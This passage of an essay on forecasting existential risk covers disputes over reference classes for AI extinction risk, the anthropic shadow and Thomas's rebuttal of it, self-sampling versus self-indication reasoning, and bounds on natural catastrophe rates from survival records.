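Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They accept that choosing a class always takes some intuition, but suggest that for car insurance the choice might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is even less like anything in the past. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons because none of these bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

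Asteroids are an exception among extinction threats because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, since the whole process is physical. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no similar relationship between a small accident with a chatbot and the loss of control over a much more capable system.

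Freitas-Groff's results support much of this. The averages in the table differ by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with 20% for the insurer. The figures for a more capable species apply only once one has arrived, so we can't use them to estimate whether anyone will build one.

The animal cases are still somewhat informative. They show that a more capable species can drive others to extinction without intending to, but also that many species survive. Anyone who argues that greater intelligence leads almost inevitably to the destruction of everything weaker has to explain why many mammals are still here. Freitas-Groff makes a similar reply to people who dismiss such comparisons as "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison it prefers. Some comparisons are better than others, and seeing which one a person relies on helps to locate the disagreement.

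A practical reply is that people who refuse to choose a reference class still have to make the decision the forecast was for. Suppose a safety rule for AI is worth adopting only if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. A minister who declines to estimate the risk still has to approve or reject the rule, and rejecting it has the same result as believing the risk is below 0.1%. Beard and colleagues make the related point that money spent on researching or preventing one danger isn't available for another, so people who set priorities need to compare the risks somehow.

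Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their probabilities first. Even someone who privately thinks the risk is 1% could coherently hold this view. But it concerns who should carry the burden of proof, and gives no reason to think the risk is low. It also has a drawback, which they acknowledge at the start of their essay: by the time there is concrete evidence of such a danger, it may be too late to act.

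The essay recommends policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting on the essay asks whether policies should also have to do good if the risk is high. A costly restriction on AI development might fail the essay's test but be essential if the risk is high. A government that applies only that test would reject the restriction however high the risk is.

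## Does our own survival make the historical record look too safe?

Some researchers conclude that the past looks safer than it was because the historical record can't include catastrophes that would have killed everyone, a gap known as the anthropic shadow. If they are right, the upper limits on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall drew from 200,000 years of human survival may be far too low.

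*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes the best-known argument for correcting this bias. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued that no correction is needed.

### The argument for a correction

In Ćirković and colleagues' simple model, P is the chance that a disaster happens in some period, and Q is the chance that humans survive if it does. Their example is a Toba-scale volcanic eruption, with P = 0.5 per million years and Q = 0.1.

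Suppose eruptions strike 100 of 200 Earth-like planets over the same million years, and people survive on only ten of those 100. People also survive on the 100 planets without an eruption, so 110 planets still have people. The survivors would find an eruption in the history of only ten of those 110 planets, or 1 in 11, although the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2.

In general, the share of survivors with a disaster in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

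(1 − P + PQ)/Q = (1 − 0.5 + 0.05)/0.1 = 5.5.

They take this to mean that the real probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times what we would estimate from the past. The factor grows as disasters become deadlier, and would be 50.5 if only 1% of eruptions were survivable. It has no upper limit for disasters that nobody could survive, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for such events.

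Ćirković (2007) had already given the same model and example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, and traced the effect to an asymmetry between past and future. We could never find traces of a past catastrophe big enough to kill everyone, even though one could happen in the future.

### Craters, volcanoes and colliders

The shadow should hide recent disasters more than ancient ones, because life needs time to recover. Ćirković and colleagues draw this as a diagram of severity against time, in which a sloping line separates the disasters compatible with our existence now from those that aren't. The more recent a disaster is, the milder it must have been for us to be here.

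They compare the sketch with a plot of known impact craters by age and size. The corner for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, left by the impact 66 million years ago. They point out that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre object that struck in the past million years, so the absence of such a crater can't reassure us.

The lack of giant impacts in the recent record is weak evidence that our survival makes the record look too safe. Such impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even if nobody's existence depended on their absence.

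Ćirković and colleagues think the bias affects hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and that scientists count mainly from traces on Earth. They list impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids directly, and these searches now matter more than counting craters. They can also count exploding stars in other galaxies, where a blast wouldn't have prevented our existence.

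The Moon has kept its craters far better than the Earth has, but they are a limited check on the Earth's record because scientists can't date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Supervolcanoes are probably the clearest example of a record that our survival could bias, since nearly all the evidence about them is on Earth.

The argument also applies to the use of cosmic rays as evidence that particle accelerators are safe. In 1983, Hut and Rees applied that reasoning to vacuum collapse, in which empty space would change to a different state and destroy the Earth, and pointed to about 4.5 billion years without one. Ćirković and colleagues reply that Q is zero for such an event, so anyone alive to assess the risk will find 4.5 billion safe years behind them, however high the risk is.

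This weakens the case for accelerator safety less than it seems to. They accept that nature produces far more of the risky collisions than any accelerator could. So even if the natural danger is greater than it looks, an accelerator would add only a small fraction to it.

### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but not the conclusion. Survivors do tend to have fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would predict. But a high rate of deadly eruptions also makes it unlikely that anyone survives, so our survival is evidence of a low rate. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias.

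A small example can show the cancellation. Suppose geologists divide the past into 11 periods and find one eruption, which humans survived. They know that humans have a 10% chance of surviving any given eruption. They want to compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period: 1/11, which matches the observed frequency, and 1/2, which is 5.5 times higher.

If the chance of an eruption in each period is p, the chance of surviving a period is 1 − p + 0.1p, or 1 − 0.9p. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is (1 − 0.9p)^11. The chance of surviving with exactly one eruption is 11 × p × (1 − p)^10 × 0.1, because the eruption could fall in any of the 11 periods, the other ten must be quiet, and the eruption must not be fatal.

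| | If the rate is 1/11 | If the rate is 1/2 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 9.9% | 38.6% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow comes from the second row. On planets with a rate of 1/2, survivors find an average of one eruption every 11 periods, which matches what the geologists found. On planets with a rate of 1/11, survivors find an average of only one every 101 periods, so a single eruption in 11 periods is mildly surprising. Someone who takes survival as given should therefore favour the higher rate by about 4 to 1.

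Someone who also counts survival as evidence has to include the first row. Survival favours the lower rate by 281 to 1 and the other evidence favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1, so together they favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. A geologist who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 99% sure of the lower one after counting survival as evidence, but 80% sure of the higher one after taking survival as given.

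More data wouldn't settle the two geologists' disagreement, because they disagree about which calculation to use. If the record were ten times as long and contained ten eruptions, all survivable, taking survival as given would favour the higher rate by more than 800,000 to 1, while counting it as evidence would favour the lower rate even more strongly.

Thomas thinks that people who take survival as given are committing base-rate neglect. Participants in the experiment with engineers and lawyers did the same when they relied on a personality sketch and ignored the proportions in the pool. Finding one eruption is evidence for the higher rate, but survival had already made that rate very unlikely.

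The 2010 paper itself contains a formula that supports Thomas. In a more general version of their model, Ćirković and colleagues consider k disasters in N periods, start with every disaster rate equally likely, and include the existence of an observer among the facts to be explained. As a result, they end up estimating the disaster rate exactly as a statistician would estimate the bias of a coin. The average of their formula is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. In the case they plot, with two disasters in four periods, the most likely rate is 1/2, the same as the observed frequency, so the correction of 5.5 disappears.

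### Dogs, Martians and green skies

Nobody can observe their own absence, so it may still seem that death must make a difference. Thomas tests this by starting with a case where nobody dies and changing one feature at a time.

Jacob flips a coin many times and counts the heads to find out how often they come up. His dog, Gemma, may bark each time she sees heads, but during these flips she never does. Her silence suggests that there were few heads, but Jacob already knows the number, so it gives him no further evidence about the coin. If there was one head, and Gemma stays quiet at 10% of heads, the chance of silence was 10% whether the coin was fair or heavily biased.

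A fatal eruption corresponds to the bark. In the 11-period example, there was one eruption, and the chance of surviving it was 10% under either eruption rate. The 0.1 appears in both calculations and cancels, so once the geologists have counted the eruptions, they can ignore the fact that none was fatal.

Thomas next imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns that it has had a certain number of eruptions and that humans survived them all. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so her own survival doesn't skew the record she sees. She can treat the eruptions like coin flips and conclude that the true rate is close to the observed one.

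Jack lives on Earth at the same time as Jill and has the same information about its history. Both know that Jack and Jill exist. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas doesn't see why that should affect what either of them believes about volcanoes. If Jack corrected for the shadow and Jill didn't, they would disagree about the Earth's future despite agreeing on every fact about its past. Thomas argues that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, not on what other evidence they might have had, so it doesn't matter that Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack couldn't.

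The step from Jacob's coin to Jill's volcano is easier to dispute because a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters when people reason from their own existence. Thomas holds that in normal situations people should match their beliefs to the known chances, and expects this to be one of the controversial points.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), readers also pointed to an earlier argument by Toby Crisford. Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. On average, planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes than their true rate would suggest. Yet the inhabitants have no reason to raise their estimate of that rate, because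 a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel. Anyone who thinks this reasoning doesn't apply to extinction needs to explain why.

Burock (2025) similarly argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the logic of such reasoning applies to anything that has been through an uncertain selection process, whether or not observers are involved.

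### When selection does mislead

Selection effects are real, and people who worry about the anthropic shadow often explain it with a fishing net. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She has learned almost nothing about how many small fish there are, since the net couldn't have caught them. Likewise, our history could not have included an eruption that killed everyone.

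Thomas replies that the example depends on the unstated assumption that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond. If Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish there, the big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. Our survival is like the designed net, because whether we survived depended on how often deadly eruptions happen.

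The same goes for survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher looks for ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. That none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found such people even if the diet were bad for most of those who tried it. But if the researcher had picked ten people on the diet at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence in the diet's favor.

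These cases also suggest when a correction would be right. Suppose aliens know that every planet in a large galaxy has the same eruption rate, and visit only planets where people are still alive. They would find such planets whichever rate was true, so survival on the one they visit isn't evidence for either rate. If that planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, they should take its survival as given and favour the rate of 1/2 by 4 to 1. The argument for the shadow works only if our situation is like that of a planet the aliens chose. Jill's case suggests that it isn't, since she and Jack are interested in the Earth whether or not anyone survives there.

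Eruption rates also probably vary from planet to planet, which weakens the argument further. Suppose a million planets have a rate of 1/11 and another million have a rate of 1/2. After 11 periods, about 38,600 planets of the first kind and 540 of the second have survivors with exactly one eruption on record. Nearly 99% of these survivors would be right to trust their records, because they live on planets where the rate really is 1/11. The alien example assumes that every planet has the same rate, which fits a danger that comes from the laws of physics, such as a collapse of the vacuum, better than it fits volcanoes.

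### Can we learn from something we couldn't have failed to observe?

One defense of the anthropic shadow is that people should never treat their own existence as evidence, since they could never have observed the alternative. Crisford objects with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive. If survival can't count as evidence, you should still think you are equally likely to be holding either gun.

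Suppose you now have to play again and may switch guns. If surviving the first round taught you nothing about which gun you hold, you should be willing to switch for a penny. Players who always switch must survive one shot from each gun, which has a probability of 0.999 × 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, because they only need to have picked the safer gun at the start. An onlooker would bet on the players who keep their gun, and it would be odd if the players couldn't follow the same reasoning.

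A critic of this example first argued that people must take their existence as given, because they will never find themselves in a world where they don't exist. The critic saw no reason to trust intuitions about roulette. But if the game has a second round, a player who treats survival as certain when judging the guns and as uncertain when deciding whether to fire again is using two incompatible sets of probabilities. The critic accepted this and withdrew the argument, but remained uneasy about treating non-existence as something we might have observed.

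Will Howard raised a related objection in the discussion under Rose's post, using a game in which players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar, put it back, and lose if it is red. Those still in the game after many rounds can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of losing. Every player who gets this choice has never drawn a red ball, so anyone who trusts that record will draw again, even if their jar contains many red balls. That looks like a predictable bias.

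Howard later withdrew this objection too, after simulating the game. Suppose 1,000 players have jars in which half the balls are red and another 1,000 have jars with 1% red. After five draws, about 31 players remain from the first group and 951 from the second. All of them draw again. This is a bad choice for the 31, but nobody can tell who they are, and the average risk across all the survivors is 2.6%, well below the 10% alternative. Few survivors are misled, because most players with dangerous jars have already drawn a red ball.

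The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different worry there. Most planets can't support life, and we explain why ours can by saying that we could only have found ourselves on one that does. If that reasoning is sound, he asked, why can't we explain away our lack of disasters in the same way? Trammell, another participant, answered that each quiet period on Earth is still evidence that our planet is safe and that we haven't just been lucky, though it would be a mistake to conclude from this that other planets are safe too.

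Given this distinction, part of the original argument still holds. Ćirković's 2007 paper was mainly about whether Earth's history is typical of habitable planets in our galaxy. Our survival is a poor guide to that, because people can only make observations from a planet where they survived. A forecaster estimating the risk to humans has a narrower question, for which Earth is the right planet to study.

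No direct reply to Thomas seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The EA Forum's topic page, *Anthropic shadow*, still uses a 2022 definition of the shadow as a cause of underestimated risk. In April 2026, the page's only entry from after 2024 was a repost of an older essay that supports Thomas's view.

Two recent papers address whether existence can count as evidence, though both are about life in the universe, not the rate of disasters. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that we could never observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why a world with life exists. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people apply Bayes' rule to their own existence as they would to other data. Both are closer to Thomas's position than to the view that existence can never be evidence, but the first assumes that view is wrong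 without proving it.

### What happens to the bounds on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tested their bounds against the anthropic shadow. They worried that a species might need a long time to develop the ability to study its own past. If so, any species that can study its past will find that it has survived for a long time.

In one version of their test, this development takes a fixed time, and only survival after that point counts as evidence. If it took 190,000 of our 200,000 years, 10,000 years of evidence would remain. The extinction rate that gives our survival a relative likelihood of one in a million would then rise from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 720. If development took the full 200,000 years, our survival would set no limit on the rate.

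Thomas objects that this treats as given that humans survived long enough to study fossils, which was less likely if the extinction rate was high. When he includes that survival as evidence, the time needed for development changes the likelihood of every extinction rate by the same factor, so the factor cancels, leaving the original bounds unchanged. Jill could make the same calculation from Mars by noting that humans have lasted 200,000 years and have learned to study fossils.

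### Short records are still weak evidence

Even if there is no anthropic shadow, a record without catastrophes doesn't prove that we are safe. Thomas agrees that an observed frequency of zero is almost certainly lower than the true rate, but points out that this has nothing to do with observers. Similarly, a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row probably has a chance of heads slightly above zero.

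How much a quiet period should change a forecast depends on how long it is and how sure the forecaster was beforehand. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) works through the case of nuclear war. Suppose that after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, you thought the crisis had carried a 25% chance of nuclear war, and that an equally serious crisis had a 4% chance of happening each year. That implies a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of getting through the next 62 years without a nuclear war was 0.99^62, or 54%, so it is not surprising that we did.

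Dynomight compares two people who both start from an average estimate of 1%. One thinks the true figure could easily be much lower or several times higher, and the 62 years reduce this person's estimate to 0.637%. The other is almost certain that the figure is very close to 1%, and ends at 0.986%. Neither needs to adjust for the fact that a nuclear war might have killed them.

The first result is close to what the simple formula for updating a prior would give. Someone whose estimate of 1% a year carries as much weight as having seen one war in 100 years would lower it to 1/162, or 0.62%, after 62 quiet years. Another 1,000 quiet years would lower it to 1/1,162, or 0.09%. The first 62 years therefore reduce the estimate by less than half. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.62%, the chance of a nuclear war within a century would still be about 46%.

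Dynomight thinks that many arguments about survival are really arguments about this kind of certainty. In a forced game of Russian roulette where every revolver is either fully loaded or empty, a survivor knows that theirs is empty. If every revolver instead has bullets in exactly half its chambers, a survivor learns nothing about the next shot, because they already knew how the gun was loaded. If half of the revolvers in the first game are loaded, the first shot is equally dangerous in both games, but the player is uncertain about the gun only in the first. The reasoning would be the same with bags of coloured marbles instead of guns.

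Surviving a few disasters is also only weak evidence about how deadly they are. Suppose a geologist starts by treating every possible chance of extinction from a Toba-scale eruption as equally likely. By Laplace's rule, learning that humans survived one such eruption lowers the average estimate only from 1/2 to 1/3, and surviving a dozen would lower it to 1/14, or about 7%. Evidence of how communities coped with Toba, such as the archaeological finds from South Africa, is therefore more informative than the fact that some people survived.

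People who appeal to the anthropic shadow are often right to distrust a short record, even if their explanation is wrong. Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident and announces that it is perfectly safe. We can reply that there were strong reasons to think juggling chainsaws was dangerous, and a few months without an accident isn't nearly enough to outweigh them. That is a better answer than the natural one, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here."

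## Does the answer depend on how we reason about our own existence?

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and under both, humanity's survival is evidence that deadly disasters are rare. The rules disagree about the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in history that humanity will probably end fairly soon. That argument is a separate reason for pessimism from the anthropic shadow, though the two are easy to confuse.

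Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if someone had picked a possible world according to its prior probability and then picked you at random from its observers. The self-indication assumption also gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. You know only that the machine created you. Self-sampling gives heads a 50% chance, while self-indication gives it 10% because tails would produce nine times as many people who could be you.

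### A volcano and a cold war

In the forum discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell tested both rules on a hypothetical world that lasts at most two years and has one inhabitant each year. The chance that a supervolcano ends this world after the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. You find yourself alive in the second year.

Take self-sampling first. If the risk is 1/2, the world reaches its second year half the time. Someone picked at random from its two inhabitants is then the second one half the time, which makes 1/4 overall. If the risk is 1/10, the same calculation gives 9/10 × 1/2, or 9/20. The probability of the riskier hypothesis is now

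(1/4) / (1/4 + 9/20) = 5/14 ≈ 36%.

Under self-indication, a world that lasts two years counts double because it has two inhabitants. This cancels the 1/2 chance of being the second one, leaving a weight of 1/2 for the riskier hypothesis and 9/10 for the safer one. The probability of the riskier hypothesis is again 5/14.

Bayes' rule gives the same 5/14 if we replace the danger with rain, which everyone survives. A believer in the anthropic shadow would have to say that survival is weaker evidence than a dry year or, in the extreme case, that it leaves the probability at 50%.

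Jessica Taylor had made a similar calculation for the Cold War. In Taylor's model, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two are equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Under self-sampling, the chance of being someone who lives afterwards is 1% × 1/2 on the first hypothesis and 90% × 1/2 on the second. Living afterwards is therefore 90 times as likely if the risk was the lower one, and the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 1.1%. Self-indication gives the same result. Before working through the numbers, Taylor had expected self-sampling to support the shadow.

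The 1.1% depends on Taylor's choice of two hypotheses that are very far apart, so it isn't an estimate of nuclear risk. If the choice were between a 20% and a 10% chance of extinction, survival would favour the 10% hypothesis by only 9 to 8.

### The doomsday argument

The two rules give different answers when the worlds still possible have different populations. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, that both are equally likely, and that you learn you are the 45-millionth. Under self-sampling, the chance of having that number is one in a billion in the smaller world and one in a trillion in the larger one. The evidence favours the smaller world by 1,000 to 1, so humanity will probably end after relatively few more births. Under self-indication, the larger world starts out 1,000 times as likely because it has 1,000 times as many people, which cancels the evidence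 for the smaller world and leaves the odds even.

The same disagreement appears in the first year of Trammell's small world. Self-sampling gives the riskier hypothesis a 58% chance, because a person in a short-lived world is certain to be its first inhabitant. Self-indication gives it 50%. By the second year, both rules give 36%. People who accept self-sampling should therefore lower their estimate of the risk more after surviving than people who accept self-indication, which is the opposite of what the anthropic shadow implies.

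Even if the volcano is known to have exactly a 1/2 chance of ending the world after one year, self-sampling implies that someone in the first year should put the chance at 2/3. Thomas holds that the answer should be 1/2, and thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chances depended on how many people would live afterwards.

Self-indication has problems of its own. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* applies a closely related rule to a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell. From her existence alone, she concludes with 99.9% confidence that life arises on more than 1 in 1,000 suitable planets. The paper's proposed framework avoids this result but keeps the doomsday argument's preference for small populations. It also implies that a person who learned they were the last human alive should lower their estimate of how many people had lived before them. The paper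 accepts this implication, arguing that any method of inference will mislead a few people whose evidence is unusual.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that favouring populous universes doesn't defeat the doomsday argument once we consider the different ways observers could be spread across space. It puts the current risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or at least 18% over a century. This estimate is startling because it uses so little information about actual dangers, and it depends on disputed assumptions about how to count observers. A forecaster who takes it seriously could raise their estimate somewhat, but would still have no reason to distrust the geological record.

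The choice of rule can also matter when the process that produces observers also produces the danger. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-copying machines that spread between galaxies and leave no room for life like ours. If they originate at a rate λ, the share of the universe they haven't yet reached is e^(−kλ), where k depends on their speed and how long they have had to spread. If we use self-sampling and take the present date as given, our existence in an untouched region is weak evidence about λ, since such regions would contain some observers whether λ is high or low.

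Self-indication favours whichever rate allows the most observers. Kipping assumes that a universe with more civilisations also produces more of these machines, so the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ). That number is greatest when kλ = 1, when the machines have filled 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the universe. The assumption doesn't carry over to volcanoes, because there is no reason for a universe with more civilisations to have more eruptions per planet.

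### When the shadow returns

The anthropic shadow returns if we assume both that many planets are inhabited and that we should compare ourselves only with observers who live at the same point in their planet's history.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of Trammell's world, all with the same unknown risk. If the risk is 1/2, about 500 of them have an inhabitant in the second year, and if it is 1/10, about 900 do. Someone who reasons as if they were randomly drawn from only the second-year inhabitants would be certain to find themselves alive in the second year under either hypothesis. Their survival is therefore not evidence about the risk, and the probability of the riskier hypothesis stays at 50%. The aliens who visit only planets where people are still alive are in the same position.

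The table shows the probability that someone in the second year should give to the riskier hypothesis under various assumptions:

| Situation | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, at most two years | 36% | 36% |
| One planet, at most three years | 40% | 36% |
| Two planets, at most two years | 38.5% | 36% |
| A very large number of planets | 41% | 36% |
| The same, comparing only second-year inhabitants | 50% | 36% |

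Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, worked out the two-planet case and at first said the shadow returned. Trammell replied that the gap between the two rules comes from the doomsday argument, which still has some force because the person doesn't yet know how many observers there are. Finnveden found this convincing. The gap also disappears if some planets are risky and others are safe, or if there are so many observers elsewhere that survival on one planet hardly affects the total.

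It is reasonable enough to assume that there are many inhabited planets, but the restriction to people at the same point in history is much harder to defend. Crisford asked what "the same point" would mean for aliens, since it could refer to the age of their planet, the time since life began there, or the time since they developed language. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for such a restriction, and Finnveden called it "wild".

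*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* makes a more principled objection, that the comparison group has to be at least as broad as the question. Someone who wants to know what share of the British population is Welsh will go wrong by comparing themselves only with other Welsh people. Likewise, someone who wants to know how often planets survive shouldn't compare themselves only with the inhabitants of planets that survived.

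### Using the Earth's age to correct for selection

Before Thomas's paper, researchers had tried to estimate natural risks in ways that would be valid even if the shadow were real. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, considered events that would permanently sterilise a planet or a whole region of space, such as a collapse of the vacuum. They looked for a limit on the rate of such events that didn't rely on the Earth having survived.

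They used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If sterilising events strike at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ years, a region escapes for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). A planet that forms late needs its region to escape for longer before anyone can live on it. If τ were 1 billion years, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times (e^4.1) as likely to produce observers as one that formed after 9.1 billion years, as the Earth did. Nearly all observers would then find that their planet had formed early.

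Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a model of when habitable planets form. They didn't need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that delay reduces every planet's chances by the same factor. The Earth's late formation let them rule out values of τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, 1.6 billion with 99%, and 1.1 billion with 99.9%. The last bound limits the risk to about 1 in 11 million per century.

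The model of planet formation could be off by around 20%, and the rate of sterilising events might vary slightly over time or from place to place, but Tegmark and Bostrom expected a more detailed calculation to change the limits only modestly. More importantly, their method covers only events that permanently end all life on a planet and are unrelated to human activity. It excludes nuclear war and a disease that kills every human but spares other life.

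The limit does help with particle accelerators. A safety report on an accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States estimated that nature triggers any disaster an accelerator could cause at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If so, the limit implies that the annual risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

Thomas argues that the correction was unnecessary. Our region of space has gone 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without being sterilised. Taken at face value, this rules out values of τ below about 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, since e^(−13.7/4.5) is about 5%. The correction weakened this limit to 2.5 billion years.

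Tegmark and Bostrom left out evidence by taking it as given that observers had evolved before any sterilising event and considering only what the Earth's late formation adds. The fact that observers evolved is itself evidence, because it was more likely if such events are rare. When Thomas includes it, the dates at which the Earth formed and life evolved affect the likelihood of every value of τ equally, and only the 13.7 billion years of survival matter. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the two limits differ by less than a factor of two and both imply a tiny risk on a human timescale.

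### How long do observers take to appear?

The dispute could matter more for the limits on the extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from humanity's 200,000-year survival. Their test for the anthropic shadow assumes that a species must pass some threshold, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. The result depends on how predictable the timing is.

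In their first model, the threshold is a single chance event that is equally likely to happen in any year. Even if this event is very rare, our long history is still evidence against a high extinction rate. Suppose the event takes a million years on average, while extinction typically comes after 1,000 years. Most species in this position die out before crossing the threshold. The few that cross it do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would have a much shorter history than ours.

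The size of the correction has a limit that we can calculate. If μ is the yearly extinction rate and t is the length of the record, the uncorrected relative likelihood is e^(−μt). As the threshold event becomes extremely rare, the corrected version approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt). Setting this to 1 in 10 gives μt = 3.89, where the uncorrected formula gives 2.30. These are the resulting limits for a record of 200,000 years:

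| Relative likelihood | Uncorrected limit | Largest correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 51,000 a year | 1.7 times |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 12,000 a year | 1.2 times |

The limits can fail if observers always take a fixed, long time to appear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models with several chance steps in a row, or with a single step that becomes more likely over time. A few steps make little difference, but many steps behave almost like a fixed delay.

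They think a fixed delay is implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who defends such a high rate with a fixed delay has to accept that we were this lucky, but deny that any species could be lucky enough to develop science early. The models with many steps have a similar problem. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a typical record would be about 190,000 years long only if there were around 16 steps, and the chance of completing them all within 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

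Archaeology also suggests that the timing wasn't fixed. Artwork and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making them as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that human groups could develop at very different speeds, though making art requires much less scientific knowledge than dating fossils.

If Thomas is right, we don't need any of these models, because the time observers take to appear cancels out, as it did for sterilising events. Someone who rejects that argument can still use the limits with a small correction, unless they are confident that science could not have arrived much sooner than it did.

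### Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival

Researchers can avoid the dispute by looking at things whose destruction we would have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter, a hypothetical dense substance that might convert whatever it touches. Either change to the Earth would kill everyone, but astronomers could still detect the mass of another planet that had changed this way from its pull on its neighbours.

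The other seven planets have together gone about 32 billion planet-years without such an event. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 11 billion per planet per year, which is tighter than the limit from the Earth's date of formation. The calculation assumes that the planets' fates are independent. If one collapsing planet would release particles that destroyed the rest, we couldn't have observed a collapse nearby, and the other planets would provide no separate evidence.

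More distant objects help close this gap. Astronomers have seen planets pass in front of other stars, so those planets haven't collapsed. Kipping mentions Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old that still has five planets smaller than Earth. Stars would capture dangerous particles more easily than planets, yet many stars are over 10 billion years old. If destruction spread outward more slowly than light, astronomers should also see dark spheres where it had already passed. Vacuum collapse is the exception, because it would spread at the speed of light and arrive without warning.

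Astronomers can also count asteroids and exploding stars directly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one dangerous supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from deep space) every 170 million years.

Supervolcanoes leave traces mainly on Earth, but we can use other species as a check, since we would be here whether or not those species had survived. If the Toba eruption was so deadly that humans survived only by luck, other great apes should show signs of a population collapse at about the same time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most don't, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Some climate records from Africa also show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and could miss a short one.

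## What can the past say about a danger that is new?

A long safe record is weak evidence about a danger that appeared recently, because most of the record comes from before the danger existed. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction was zero until 1945 and has been 1% ever since. Humanity would still have had a 0.99^81, or 44%, chance of reaching 2026. Someone who looked only at our 200,000 years of survival would see nothing alarming, yet the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.99^74, or about 52%.

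### Where to start counting

The rule of succession gives very different forecasts depending on when the count begins. After n years without an event, the chance that the next year also passes without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the chance for the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for t years gives the chance that all t years pass without an event, which simplifies to (n + 1)/(n + t + 1).

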